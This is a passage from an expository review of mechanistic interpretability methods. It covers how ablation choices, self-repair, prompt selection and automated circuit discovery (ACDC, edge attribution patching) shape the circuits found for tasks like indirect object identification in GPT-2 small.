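As with normalized patching scores, averaging before dividing can give a very different result from averaging afterward. Suppose two prompts have the following logit differences.

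| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Second prompt | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Mean | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, which in this example gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 137.5%. Neither figure reveals that the circuit is too weak on the first prompt and too strong on the second. If the circuit's logit differences were 3.5 and 1, Wang and colleagues' method would give exactly 100% even though the circuit matched the model on neither prompt. On the real prompts, averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores. Miller and colleagues encourage researchers to report a circuit's worst-case performance as well as its average.

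The score also rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more ABC prompts, which contain three unrelated names, to compute the averages for mean ablation. This may be because the average over a small sample still contains traces of particular names.

The replacement value also mattered in the 2026 tests by Zhang and colleagues, who scored the circuit relative to a model with every head ablated. Switching from mean to resample ablation lowered the circuit's faithfulness from 96% to 64%, but raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 15% to 41%. Part of this increase may be coincidence, because the test allowed only two answers, so a circuit that makes more mistakes will also share more of the model's. On prompts that the model answered correctly, the circuit's agreement with it fell from 99.5% to 91.2%.

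### An edge that carries only positional information

In a trained model, nobody knows the correct circuit in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects a bad circuit or a bad test. Miller and colleagues therefore also studied models built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into the parameters of a small transformer. One of these models, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". For the sequence y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4.

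The model computes them in three steps:

1. The input supplies a vector for each position, containing the character and its place in the sequence.
2. An MLP block marks each "x" with 1 and every other character with 0, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.
3. An attention head uses the positions to select the current and earlier characters, and averages their marks. At the third position it averages 0, 1 and 0, which gives 0.33.

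The head receives the marks from the MLP block and the positions through a direct edge from the input. Whether that direct edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation method.

With resample ablation, the researcher replaces the edge's value with its value from another sequence, such as z, w, w, y, x. This changes the characters, but the head doesn't use the characters from this edge. The positions are the same in every sequence, so the output doesn't change, and the edge is not part of the circuit.

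Zero ablation deletes the positions as well. The head then lacks information about which characters came earlier, so its output changes and the edge counts as part of the circuit. Conmy and colleagues included the edge in the correct circuit when they tested search algorithms that used resample ablation, so the algorithms appeared wrong when they left it out.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not define an optimal circuit unless the researcher also specifies the ablation method and the metric. They write, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." For indirect object identification (IOI), they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if it should explain only the choice between the two names.

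X-Proportion is enough to establish the general conclusion, because both experiments use the same prompts and model, and each circuit is correct for its own test. Anyone who reads the program can see that the head uses positions, so the model's mechanism is not in doubt. It remains open whether supplying the positions is part of the capacity to be explained or a background condition. In Cummins's terms, the edge has a function in an analysis that includes keeping track of positions, but not in one that takes the positions for granted.

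The advice to use zero ablation to find the components that make the model output a name is less convincing. Zero ablation also removes constant values that later components may need for unrelated reasons, so it could identify many components that have nothing to do with names. A corrupted prompt whose next word should not be a name would be a more direct test.

The order of averaging and the number of ABC prompts affect the IOI score without changing what the model has to do. Miller and colleagues think some choices have a right answer: researchers who describe a circuit by its edges should test it by ablating edges, and those who specify token positions should test it at those positions. The replacement value differs from these choices because it can determine which parts of the computation the circuit has to explain, as it does in X-Proportion.

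### When other components compensate

All these methods change a model and measure how it then behaves, but other components may compensate for the change, as the backup name movers do. McGrath and colleagues studied this compensation on 1,209 prompts about facts, measuring each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond.

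Researchers expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, because removal should also disrupt later layers that depend on it. In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect was smaller because later parts of the model made up for some of the loss, which is called self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the difference between how much a head contributes to the correct token's logit and how much that logit falls when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

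McGrath and colleagues found two causes of self-repair. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more than usual, as layer 20 did when they ablated the attention in layer 18. In other cases, late MLP blocks that normally lower the logit of the preferred answer lowered it less. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP block responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no component has taken over the head's role. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, the two mechanisms reversed about 70% of the drop in the logit.

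*Copy Suppression* applied a similar analysis to single heads in the IOI circuit. After removing the three name movers, it measured the change in each later head's contribution to the logit difference and divided that by the total change across all later components. This gives each head's share of the repair, whether the head now adds more to the logit difference or subtracts less from it.

Self-repair varies too much for researchers to correct an ablation score with a fixed factor. Rushing and Nanda found that the repair sometimes exceeded a head's original contribution, so that removing the head improved the prediction. A few neurons often did much of the repair, but not always the same ones. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

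Self-repair can therefore change which components a researcher selects. Suppose one head contributes 1 to the logit and the model makes up for 70% of that when the head is ablated, while another head contributes 0.4 and the model makes up for none of it. Ablation gives the first head a score of 0.3 and the second a score of 0.4, so a cutoff of 0.35 would exclude the head that contributes more. Rushing and Nanda think such errors mainly affect borderline cases. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and ablation still detects them even if it greatly underestimates them. It misses them only when the repair is complete, which can happen on narrow sets of prompts.

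McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for the output is the one that produces the effect in the intact model or the one that compensates after the ablation. If the capacity belongs to the intact model, the direct effect is better evidence for components that act directly on the output. It is weak evidence for early components, which contribute almost entirely through later ones. To study early components, researchers need methods such as path patching that hold the other routes fixed.

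Some components that seem to be backups may have the same function as those they replace. Rushing and Nanda discuss the possibility that several heads can each perform a task if earlier heads have not already done so. As evidence, they report that the backup name movers in GPT-2 small move names on some ordinary text, and that these heads also began to do so on IOI prompts when given the input that the regular name movers receive. The label "backup" may therefore describe how the heads behave on IOI prompts rather than a permanent difference between two kinds of head. The hypothesis does not cover every component, since induction heads and previous token heads do not seem to have backups.

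### A replacement that does the least damage

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to make the replacement value less arbitrary. They distinguish between the harm an ablation does by deleting information the model needs and the harm it may do by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. In the example of the head that outputs 12 or 8, replacing 12 with 8 deletes the correct signal and supplies a false one. A replacement that never occurs naturally can also disrupt later components. To find out how much the model depends on the head's information, researchers should measure the harm from deletion and minimize spoofing.

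Their solution, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with whatever constant does the least damage:

*a*\* = the constant *a* that minimizes the average loss on the task's prompts

Here the loss measures how far the ablated model's output is from the full model's, for instance by KL divergence. Since *a*\* is the same for every prompt, it contains no information about any particular prompt. Suppose zero ablation of a component gives an average loss of 0.9, mean ablation gives 0.5, and the best constant, *a*\*, gives 0.3. All three methods delete everything the component could convey about the individual prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the extra loss of 0.6 under zero ablation and 0.2 under mean ablation to spoofing.

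"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" proves that replacing a component's output with the constant that minimizes loss gives a loss at least as low as any other method that ignores the current prompt. Zero and mean ablation each use a constant, so they cannot do better than the best one. Resample ablation with randomly chosen prompts uses many different values, and its loss is the average of the losses those values would give as constants. That average cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant.

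Li and Janson compared the ablation methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using IOI prompts. Their version of resample ablation took each replacement value from a randomly chosen IOI prompt. They also used counterfactual ablation, which takes the value from the same sentence with different names. This preserves most of the context, and they consider it the best of the earlier methods when suitable prompts exist.

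| Method | Correlation with the ranking from counterfactual ablation | Loss from optimal ablation as a share of this method's loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, zero ablation caused about nine times as much loss as optimal ablation. It also ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, so a researcher who kept only the highest-ranked components could get a different circuit with each of those two methods.

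The choice of ablation method also affected how good the human-made IOI circuit looked. Under the other methods, a search algorithm found circuits with fewer edges and about 85% less loss than the human-made one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Li and Janson argue that the human-made circuit contains the important components and that the earlier methods exaggerated its shortcomings.

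They also used optimal ablation instead of Gaussian noise to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the correct answer's lost probability, while restoring any five layers with noise recovered at most 20.2%. In the middle layers, where optimal ablation found almost no effect, noise still showed an average recovery of 7%. Zhang and Nanda found the reverse for MLP blocks, where noise produced the sharper peak, but they compared noise with replacing tokens rather than with optimal ablation.

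Optimal ablation still favors one definition of the task. Researchers fit the constant to the task's prompts, so it can replace any component whose useful output is the same on all of them. For example, if a head always signals that a name comes next, a constant can supply that signal, and the head may appear unnecessary. The constant also depends on which loss the researcher minimizes. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, since every possible value might convey information to later components.

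Optimal ablation had less of an advantage in later tests. When Zhang and colleagues used it on the human-made IOI circuit, faithfulness was 91%, but the circuit reproduced only 10% of the model's errors, fewer than under mean or resample ablation. In *MIB*, the benchmark of circuit-finding methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) combined a fast approximation of activation patching with different replacement values. They scored each combination by the average gap between its circuits and the full model across many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the score was 0.03 with counterfactual prompts, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation.

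Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual prompts to score best in this comparison, because they also used such prompts to evaluate the circuits. This bias did not affect their test on a model they had trained to implement a known IOI circuit, where they measured how well each method ranked the true edges above the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, mean ablation scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and counterfactual prompts 0.73. To save computation, they had fitted the constants for optimal ablation in advance, whereas Li and Janson fit them together with the circuit, so the benchmark tested a weaker version of optimal ablation. Even that version took too long to run on the larger models.

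## How the choice of prompts selects components

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small is one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. It lowers the score of the correct name on IOI prompts, but removing it makes the model's predictions worse on ordinary text. A researcher who knew only the IOI results might wrongly expect the model to predict text better without it.

### Head 10.7 on ordinary text

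*Copy Suppression* examined head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public re-creation of the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. Words that have appeared in a passage are often likely to appear again, but the model's earlier layers sometimes overestimate this likelihood. Given "All's fair in love and", they predict a second "love". Head 10.7 then attends back to "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. The paper calls this copy suppression.

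Some of the evidence comes directly from the head's parameters. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, a head that receives the prediction of a token attends to that token more than to any other. For 84.70%, the token it attends to is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. These calculations use simplified inputs, so the researchers also tested the account on real text. They removed everything from the head's output except copy suppression, in two steps:

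1. Keep only what the head gathers from the 5% of context tokens that the model most strongly predicts will come next, and replace the rest with averages.
2. From what remains, keep only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from.

They then compared the result with ablating the head's whole direct effect on the output:

share explained = 1 − (KL divergence with only copy suppression kept / KL divergence with the direct effect ablated)

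The measured share was 76.9%, about what would result if the full ablation moved the output by 0.100 on average and the reduced head moved it by 0.023. This result is much broader than a patching score on one task, although it cannot be used to predict when the head will act or how strongly.

The head also lowers the model's average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Whether a head does this depends on the mix of prompts, as an invented example shows. Suppose "love" and "war" are the only options and have equal logits, so each has a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The head lowers the logit of "love" by 1, which raises the probability of "war" to 0.73. The loss then falls by 0.38 if the next word is "war" and rises by 0.62 if it is "love". The head therefore helps on average if copying "love" is wrong in more than 62% of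 cases.

In the IOI prompts, copying is always the right choice. The name movers predict "Mary", which already appears in the sentence, and head 10.7 suppresses it as it would suppress "love". This also explains why the negative name movers take part in self-repair. When researchers remove the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the self-repair on IOI prompts to these negative heads. On repeated strings of random tokens, head 10.7 similarly lowers the score of the token that would continue the repetition.

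In Cummins's terms, the head has one ability that contributes differently to different capacities. In an analysis of how GPT-2 small predicts ordinary text, its function is to limit excessive copying. The head does not help the model favor "Mary" over "John", but it does help explain why the model is only moderately confident in "Mary". The name "negative name mover" describes the head's effect on one set of prompts, but researchers can look for the operation called "copy suppression" on any text.

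It is unclear why training produced such a head. Wang and colleagues suspected that negative heads limit overconfidence, and *Copy Suppression* found that head 10.7 reduces overconfidence while most heads increase it. But this reduction could be a side effect of suppressing indiscriminate copying.

### When both names are repeated

A few extra words can also change what the other heads in the IOI circuit contribute. When Wang and colleagues repeated "Mary", the model's error rate rose to 23.4% and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. They noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Their analysis didn't cover this behavior, because neither the IOI prompts nor the ABC prompts repeat both names.

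Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the circuit fails on prompts that repeat both names. The procedure proposed for the model would have no name left to output on these prompts, because it drops every name that occurs twice. One set of prompts inserts "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so that both names occur twice. Another also inserts "Mary sat on a bench", which adds a third "Mary". The table gives the average logit differences on 200 prompts of each type.

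| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model | Original IOI circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | Not needed |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit still worked, and with three occurrences of "Mary" it favored the correct name more than twice as strongly as the full model did.

Nainani and colleagues traced this success to the ablation. The original circuit includes the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John", since no other name repeats in a normal IOI prompt. To test the circuit, researchers ablate every path outside it, including the paths that would carry the signal that "Mary" is repeated. The S-inhibition heads then receive only the signal that "John" is repeated, which is enough to determine the answer. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and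 the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit.

The researchers used path patching again to search for circuits on the altered prompts, and found the same 26 heads. The only additions were 10 edges for each extra "Mary", which connect it to the duplicate token and previous token heads. These edges make the circuit worse at choosing "Mary" and generally closer to the full model. Heads that help the model by detecting a repeated "John" also hinder it by detecting a repeated "Mary". The label "S-inhibition", where S stands for subject, is therefore too narrow, and Nainani and colleagues call the S-inhibition heads "inhibition heads" instead.

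The reuse of every head is impressive, but the new circuits are only partial explanations. With two occurrences of "Mary", adding the edges narrowed the gap between the circuit and the full model only slightly, from 0.60 above to 0.50 below. With three occurrences, the gap shrank much more, from 1.95 to 0.25. The researchers also started their search for edges from the original circuit, which favored solutions that kept it intact.

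How the model chooses between two repeated names is only partly clear. Previous token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary". Name order also affects the circuit's score on normal IOI prompts, but only one name repeats in those prompts, so the head does not have to favor one repeated name over another.

### Prompts on which the circuit fails

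The IOI circuit can fail even when the sentence structure stays the same. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the prompts on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. They ran the IOI and greater-than circuits with resample ablation and measured the KL divergence between the two outputs on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts.

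The prompts form two kinds of pairs. Matched pairs share every detail that the task does not involve, such as the place and the object in indirect object identification (IOI). In free pairs, these details can differ, so a prompt about a kiss in a garden might be paired with a corrupted prompt about a snack in a house.

| KL divergence from the full model | Matched pairs | Free pairs |
|---|---|---|
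| IOI, average | 0.59 | 5.15 |
| IOI, exceeded by 1% of pairs | 2.49 | 9.25 |
| Greater-than, average | 0.08 | 2.09 |
| Greater-than, exceeded by 1% of pairs | 0.33 | 4.23 |

The published explanation of the IOI circuit was meant to cover only the choice between two names, and it gives no role to the place or object. The researchers defend free pairs by arguing that, if this explanation were complete, changing the place or object outside the circuit should not matter. In eight of the ten worst free pairs, the circuit's top prediction was "them" rather than a name, a failure that the logit difference would have ignored.

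The matched pairs are stronger evidence against the circuit because they show it failing at the task Wang and colleagues proposed it for. In all ten worst cases, the full model ranked the correct name first, while the circuit ranked the repeated name first. In one prompt, Brandon and Rachel have fun in a garden and Rachel gives someone a kiss. The model answered "Brandon", but the circuit answered "Rachel".

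The circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit contribute only when the sentence involves a romantic object, but they did not identify any. Romantic objects also do not explain every failure, since four of the ten worst free pairs involved giving someone a basketball.

If some components affect the output only for certain objects, whether they count as part of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit would depend on how often those objects appear in the prompts. The prompts used eight objects equally often. A component that added 2 to the logit difference for kisses and nothing for the other objects would have an average effect of 0.25. With a cutoff of 0.5, a researcher would exclude it from the IOI circuit but include it in a circuit for sentences about kisses.

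The greater-than circuit performed better. Its worst cases paired start years such as 1694, which leave few valid endings, with corrupted prompts that allow almost any ending. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit and the full model gave the same most likely year.

### Circuits for single prompts

An average also cannot reveal whether the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, needs no corrupted prompt and begins with the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head it reaches, it asks why the head attends to a particular token:

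1. Split the vectors that the head reads into the contributions of earlier components.
2. Split each contribution further, along the directions to which the head's parameters are sensitive. Each piece is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each signal adds to the attention weight, and remove the largest ones until the weight falls below a threshold.
4. Record the removed signals as edges, and repeat the procedure for the heads that sent them.

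The indirect object identification (IOI) circuits for different prompts form distinct clusters. In GPT-2 small, the clusters depend strongly on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they depend on smaller changes in wording. Attention heads receive systematically different signals in different clusters, which the researchers interpret as different mechanisms for identifying the indirect object. Across IOI prompts in four languages, the model reused components, but the signals were often specific to one language. Related languages had more similar circuits.

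Differences between circuits do not always mean different mechanisms, as Makou and colleagues showed with circuits for common and rare words. Franco and colleagues have stronger evidence for their interpretation than comparing edges alone would provide, because they also examined what the signals carry. An automated procedure found a short description that fit better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

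Their circuits are also selected by a narrower criterion than those found by patching. ACC++ selects a signal because it affects where a head attends, not because removing it changes the answer. The researchers found that removing some of the signals often affected IOI performance. Still, a component could be included in the circuit for one prompt because it directs a head's attention, even if another component would have led the model to the same name.

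The results from Nainani and colleagues and from Franco and colleagues are compatible because the same heads can take part in every version of a task while passing each other different information. In that case, the task has one circuit if a circuit is defined as a list of heads, but several if the definition includes the signals between them.

### The same components in unrelated tasks

If one set of heads serves many versions of IOI, it may also serve other tasks. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

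They built each task's circuit from 1,000 examples. For every example, they scored the attention heads and MLP blocks and kept the top 10%. A component belonged to the task circuit if it appeared in at least half of these individual circuits. For the scoring they used two fast approximations of activation patching, called EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate the effects of all components together instead of patching each one. They then measured three properties:

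- **Reuse** is the average share of an individual circuit that also belongs to the task circuit.
- **Necessity** is the accuracy lost by removing the task circuit, beyond the loss from removing a random set of the same size, as a share of the original accuracy.
- **The specificity gap** is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is removed.

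Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers a model's score on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing each of the other five circuits in turn lowers it by an average of 58. The specificity gap is 2 points, so the addition circuit matters barely more for addition than the other circuits do.

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. The table gives the median reuse and the averages of the other two measures.

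| Parts | Scoring method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

Most of the same heads and MLP blocks recur from one example of a task to the next, but they are hardly specific to that task. Few neurons recur across examples, but removing those that do harms their own task far more than it harms other tasks.

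The size of the components explains much of this reversal. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, and an individual circuit contains about 24 components. Under EAP-IG, nearly all of these were MLP blocks, so circuits for almost any task would contain nearly the same blocks. Addition and science questions may use different neurons within a block, but removing the block disables both sets. Dividing the model into neurons separates the tasks, but it also separates examples of the same task that use different neurons.

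The pattern was similar under mean ablation, where the gaps for heads and MLP blocks were 1.6 and 6.9 points. However, accuracy can understate how specific a circuit is to its task. If removing either of two circuits reduces accuracy on a task to zero, the gap is zero, even if removing one of them would reduce accuracy more in a model that is more robust to ablation. Addition also had some components of its own. Removing the components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

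IOI was the exception among the neuron circuits, since removing its circuit did not reduce accuracy on IOI. A further experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Li and Subramani divided the model's activations into learned features, patterns that a separately trained network extracts. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing the features that scored highest on each example made the correct name more than 100,000 times less probable. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from example to example. Keeping only the parts that recur could therefore discard those that produce the answer.

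The scoring method also affects which components are selected. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

### Being needed and being specific

A component is necessary for a task if removing it harms performance on that task. It is specific to the task if removing it harms performance on that task more than on others. In Cummins's factory, the power supply is necessary for every product on the assembly line but isn't specific to any of them. A worker who only paints radios is specific to radios.

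A component has a causal-role function if it contributes to a capacity in a way that helps explain that capacity. Necessity is good evidence of a contribution, but Cummins's kidney example shows that a component can have a function without being necessary. Specificity is less closely tied to function than necessity is. An animal needs its heart for running, digesting and almost everything else, yet the heart still functions as a pump in the circulation of blood. The low specificity gaps therefore do not show that heads and MLP blocks lack functions in the six tasks.

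Shared components limit how much a circuit explains. An analysis of addition that lists the same MLP blocks as an analysis of IOI explains how the model adds only if it also describes what those blocks do differently on the two tasks. For some attention heads, one general description may be enough. All six task circuits in Llama-3.2-3B share 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads gives much of its attention to digits in addition problems and to names in IOI prompts, so it may gather whatever content the task requires. Like copy suppression, this would be one operation that serves many capacities.

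Researchers sometimes make a stronger claim, that a circuit is the mechanism for one task or that two tasks share an algorithm. For example, Jack Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the attention heads in a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 medium also belonged to a circuit for naming the colors of objects, and took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that the overlap could also come from components the model needs for almost any task. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to include unrelated tasks in the comparison. Specificity matters even more when researchers want to remove only one ability from a model, because deleting a component that many tasks need would damage them all.

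## Automated circuit discovery and its sensitivity to settings

Wang and colleagues chose each experiment on the IOI circuit by hand. An algorithm can run thousands of such experiments unattended, but researchers still have to choose the metric, the corrupted prompts, the replacement value and the threshold for keeping an edge. Conmy and colleagues ran their algorithm, ACDC, under several combinations of these settings and got very different circuits.

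### ACDC step by step

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) treats the model as a graph whose edges connect the components. It starts with the whole graph and deletes edges in this order:

1. Copy the full graph. The copy is the candidate circuit.
2. Sort the components from output to input, so that each one comes before the components that feed it.
3. Take the next component and temporarily remove one of the edges that enter it. The component now receives the activation from the corrupted prompt along that edge.
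4. Run the candidate and calculate the KL divergence of its output from the full model's, averaged over the prompts.
5. Compare the result with the KL divergence before the removal. If it rose by less than the threshold τ, discard the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
6. Repeat for the component's other edges, then move to the next component. The edges that survive are the circuit.

The test in step 5 is

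discard the edge if KL(full, candidate without the edge) − KL(full, candidate) < τ

An invented model has an early head A and a later head B. The input feeds into both heads and directly into the output, A feeds into B, and both heads feed into the output. The table shows how the KL divergence changes when ACDC tests each of these six edges.

| Edge tested | τ = 0.10 | τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0 to 0.50, keep | 0 to 0.50, keep |
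| A → output | 0 to 0.06, discard | 0 to 0.06, keep |
| Input → output | 0.06 to 0.07, discard | 0 to 0.01, discard |
| A → B | 0.07 to 0.15, discard | 0.01 to 0.08, keep |
| Input → B | 0.15 to 0.60, keep | 0.01 to 0.41, keep |
| Input → A | 0.15 to 0.15, discard | 0.01 to 0.15, keep |

At the higher threshold, the circuit runs from the input through B to the output, without head A. At the lower threshold, it includes A and keeps five of the six edges.

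The last row shows that A matters more than the first run suggests. Corrupting A's input corrupts everything A sends and raises the KL divergence by 0.14, which is above both thresholds. ACDC still discards A at τ = 0.10 because A's contribution is split between two edges, and removing them in turn raises the divergence by 0.06 and 0.08. The threshold also limits only the increase from each removal, not the total. The first circuit ends with a KL divergence of 0.15, and in a model with thousands of edges many small increases can add up.

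The order of the tests can also matter, as it does with the inputs to an OR gate. Conmy and colleagues usually tested the highest-numbered head in a layer first, but on a task about repeated text they got better results by starting with the lowest.

### What ACDC recovered

On the greater-than task, ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the circuit included all five types of component they had identified. But ACDC recovered only about a quarter of the handmade circuit, which has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version. On the IOI task, one run selected nine heads, all of which belong to Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit.

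Conmy and colleagues evaluated ACDC over many thresholds, treating the handmade circuits as correct. At each threshold they calculated the share of correct edges that ACDC found and the share of other edges that it included. They summarized the results as the area under a curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5. They joined the points on the curve pessimistically, which lowers the scores somewhat.

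| Task | KL divergence, corrupted activations | Task's own metric, corrupted activations | KL divergence, zeros | Task's own metric, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Compiled model, share of "x" | Not applicable | 0.679 | Not applicable | 1.000 |
| Compiled model, reversing a list | Not applicable | 0.200 | Not applicable | 1.000 |

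No combination of settings works best on every task. Replacing activations with zeros recovers the circuits of both compiled models perfectly at any threshold above zero, while using corrupted activations does poorly. However, Miller and colleagues showed that the "correct" circuit for the first of these models itself assumes zero ablation. On IOI, switching from corrupted activations to zeros lowers the AUC from 0.869 to 0.539 under the KL divergence.

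The effect of the metric also varies by task. Logit difference, the task-specific metric for both IOI and the Python task, does much worse than KL divergence on IOI but about as well on the Python task. Conmy and colleagues describe it as better on the Python task, although it scores slightly lower in their table.

The 68-edge circuit came from a run that used the task's own metric, the probability difference, which has an AUC of only 0.461 in the greater-than row. One threshold gave a circuit with no false edges, but the setting performed badly over the full range of thresholds. A researcher studying a new task has no handmade circuit to help identify the good threshold.

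### Why ACDC misses negative heads

When ACDC uses the logit difference, it discards an edge unless removing it lowers the logit difference by at least the threshold τ. Suppose removing an edge from a negative name mover raises the logit difference from 3.5 to 3.8. The drop is −0.3, which is below every positive threshold, so ACDC discards the edge. Conmy and colleagues found no negative name movers with this metric at any threshold. Some of their small IOI circuits reached logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

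One fix is to keep the candidate circuit's logit difference close to the full model's, but this proved unstable. When the candidate's logit difference exceeds the model's, removing a component that raises it brings the two closer, so ACDC discards components it would otherwise keep. During one run, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0.

The KL divergence did reveal the negative name movers, but only at a threshold of 0.00398, about a fourteenth of the threshold that gave the nine-head circuit. The resulting circuit had 443 edges and included several heads, such as 9.2 and 11.11, that Wang and colleagues had not reported. Including these heads may be a mistake, or they may affect parts of the output that the logit difference does not measure.

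### Published circuits as an answer key

An AUC is only as reliable as the reference circuit used to compute it. Wang and colleagues' circuit lists only attention heads, but Conmy and colleagues converted it into 1,041 edges, including all the connections between the MLP blocks and those heads. For the greater-than task, they left out many connections in the handmade circuit because these would have made up more than half of the edges.

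A search may disagree with a reference list of components because it made a mistake or because it measured something different. For example, a search with the KL divergence could correctly keep a head that makes names more likely than "the", but that head would count as a false detection if the list was based on the logit difference.

The published circuit used as an answer key can also contain errors. The one for the Python task included two heads, 0.2 and 0.4, that did not matter on the test prompts. ACDC also found head 1.0, which was missing from the original eight-head circuit and was later added by the researchers who had published it.

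Close agreement with a handmade circuit also doesn't mean that a circuit works. On the Python task, one ACDC run found a 34-edge circuit that closely matched the 37-edge handmade one. The full model had an average logit difference of 0.48 in favor of the right answer, but the two circuits scored −1.7 and −1.6, so both favored a wrong answer. A 98-edge circuit that ACDC found using the logit difference matched the handmade circuit less well, but its score of 0.32 was much closer to the full model's.

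Conmy and colleagues also used a test that doesn't require knowing the correct circuit in advance. They scrambled a model's parameters so that it could no longer do the task, and ran the searches on it. A good search should fail, since there is no circuit to find. ACDC did better on this test than two rival methods, which could sometimes assemble a circuit that imitated the original model.

### Estimating all the edges at once

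ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests, and its larger IOI searches took several hours. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects together. It uses the gradient, which measures how fast the metric changes as an activation changes slightly. For an activation that is a single number, the estimate is

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient on the clean prompt

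For a vector, the researcher multiplies each number's change by its gradient and adds the results. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied this to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). It needs two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, which calculates all the gradients. The researcher ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps as many of the top edges as desired. Because the ranking ignores sign, edges from negative heads can enter the circuit even when the metric is the logit difference.

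Edge attribution patching (EAP) assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate as an activation changes. Suppose an activation is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric rises by 1 for each unit of activation up to 2, then stays flat. Patching lowers the metric from 2 to 0, an effect of −2. But the gradient at 4 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

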